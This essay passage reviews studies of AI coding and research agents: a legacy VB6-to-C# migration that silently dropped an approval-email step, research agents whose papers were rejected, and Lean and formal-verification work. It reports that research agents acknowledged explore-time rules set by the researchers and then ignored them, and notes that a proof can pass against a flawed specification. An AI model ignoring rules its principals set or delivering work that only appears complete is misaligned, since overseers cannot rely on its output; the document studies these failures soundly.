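In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), the trouble was mostly what the agent left out, whereas the incidents above involved an agent doing something nobody wanted. The researchers used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to move 12 features of a Brazilian company's shopping mall management software from Visual Basic 6, an obsolete programming language, to C#. They set the goal, the structure of the new code and its conventions, and gave the agent the old code to read. They started each migration with a single prompt and did not intervene until it was finished.

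One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, had already listed the 331 business rules and database operations that the new code needed to reproduce. It reproduced 70 per cent of them. The share was 92 per cent for simple features and 47 per cent for complex ones. The 100 failures break down as follows:

| What the agent did | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out something in a neighbouring module, such as data import or reports | 42 |
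| Left out a database operation | 22 |
| Left out a rule | 20 |
| Left out a connection to another module | 10 |
| Wrote code that behaved wrongly | 6 |

Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions. The most worrying example is in the purchase request feature. When approval levels were in use, the old program could email the people who had to approve a request, and the request stayed pending until they approved it. The new program saves every request as open and emails nobody. An employee who submits a request would see nothing odd, and an approver would notice only that fewer emails were arriving.

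The agent carried over business rules most reliably when the old program stated them explicitly and kept them together. In three of the four medium-sized features, it carried over between 92 and 95 per cent of the rules, which were mostly in well-organised files. In the fourth, whose rules were scattered through the code for the input screens, it carried over half. It also missed implicit rules. For example, one list of brands in the old program showed only records with an identification number above zero. This filter kept out invalid records, but nothing labelled it as a rule.

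A plan to "move the purchase request feature to C#" would have looked complete to most reviewers. A plan that listed every rule would have been more useful, since the maintainer could have checked it for the approval step. However, an agent that overlooks a rule when writing the code may well overlook it when writing the list. The researchers avoided this problem by running the old and new programs on the same cases and comparing the resulting databases. This can expose a missing step that nobody mentioned, if one of the cases triggers it.

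The migrations took 59 minutes and cost $50.29 in all, so a company could afford many more attempts. Alves and colleagues deliberately allowed only one attempt per feature, and they expect a process with feedback to do better. They studied only one company's software, and only two of the 12 features were complex. A second engineer agreed with the maintainer on 149 of the 160 business rules, so the main finding doesn't depend much on who did the marking.

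### Good engineering and rejected research

Researchers who delegate a question have no old program to compare the answer with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert review instead. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

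The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given a different kind of data from before. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People intervened only to help with a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

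The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They did not object to the engineering, and they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They might well have approved the initial plans if they had reviewed only those.

The agents went wrong in later decisions. Both tested their hypotheses mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent that studied personas had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called that "a huge leap". The agent still had 110 hours left but never started again with a new approach.

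The research question leaves open how much evidence is enough to abandon an idea, so that choice is a detail in the sense used here. In these cases it decided the result. Competent analysts of the same data can disagree without anyone being wrong, but the graders considered these choices plainly unsound.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more useful. A researcher who had read the first of these reviews could have sent the agent back to look for better data. Like the interventions by Cocoa's users, this would have happened during the work, and it would have depended on the researcher's knowledge of the field.

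More detailed instructions were only a partial substitute. Agents committed themselves too early in trial runs, so Kirgis and colleagues set rules for how long to explore. The agents acknowledged the rules but later ignored them. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

This study covers only two questions, and its graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the second paper towards its negative conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the failures on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to one model, although it did find a more realistic dataset. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers doubt that AI research will soon start accelerating on its own. They had not yet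 tested newer models, which might judge the evidence better.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a person can sometimes specify the result exactly and leave everything else open. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Its creator, de Moura, explains in his slides *Lean* that the user has to trust only the kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof and rejects an incorrect one. It doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

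Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but in ordinary mathematical prose. People fixed that one statement, and Claude worked largely by itself on the rest. The final proof uses 29,511 supporting theorems, all of which a machine rechecked, according to Anthropic.

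That is far more detail than anyone leaves open in a letter or an app, yet it takes almost no control away from a person who wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the answer would have been the same if Claude had chosen 20,000 different steps. Someone who wants to know *why* it is true, or to use the method on another problem, may care very much about the steps and can still be disappointed by a proof that passes the checker.

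Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers to contradict it. Some mistakes are harder to notice. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem can therefore look identical to the textbook version but differ from it in some cases.

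This risk is small for Fermat's theorem, since the statement fits on a line and Lean's shared library already contained a version to compare it with. But a new result may rest on pages of new definitions. A mathematician then has to read them all, because one wrong definition can make a hard problem easy even if every step of the proof is valid.

A proof checker rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign, but in a manuscript without code, a human reader has to catch the error. Even a manuscript that comes with code can contain such an error. If somebody corrects the sign while translating the argument into code, the code can pass while the manuscript remains wrong.

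### Software with proofs attached

Programmers can use the same kind of checker for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. A library is code that other programs reuse, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of products. The proofs cover the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so they don't rely on software correctly translating the programmer's text into those instructions.

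The properties came from existing tests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the libraries had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. During the work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

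This works well partly because nearly everyone wants the same thing. Hardly any user of a library would want a malicious file to overwrite the computer's memory, so a developer can forbid that without asking. But no checker can tell from the letter whether the landlord wants to make the promise about the boiler.

Freedom from memory errors is also a weak guarantee, since a library for opening photographs could have it and still show every picture upside down. The project went further with zlib, a widely used compression method, and proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard. People had already agreed in writing on what zlib should do, which is seldom true of a bookmark manager or a purchasing system.

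For most programs, someone has to write that description first. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and requires only that the result be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the result contain the same items as the original list. The missing line is easy to see here, but a real specification may need hundreds of lines.

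*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the hard part has moved from finding proofs to choosing what to prove. It discusses a run in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of Anthropic's code libraries. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but don't think such a run can establish that the code is correct. They have a commercial interest in saying so, because they work at a company that sells verification. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

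The migrated purchasing software shows how this could happen. If an agent had written a specification from the new code and then proved that the code met it, the proof would have passed, but the approvers would still have received no emails because the specification would have had the same gap as the code. If the agent had worked from the old code, the specification might have included the approval step, but only if the agent recognised it as a rule. A manager who knows that large purchases need approval could find the omission without understanding the proof, by checking the specification for a sentence about approval.
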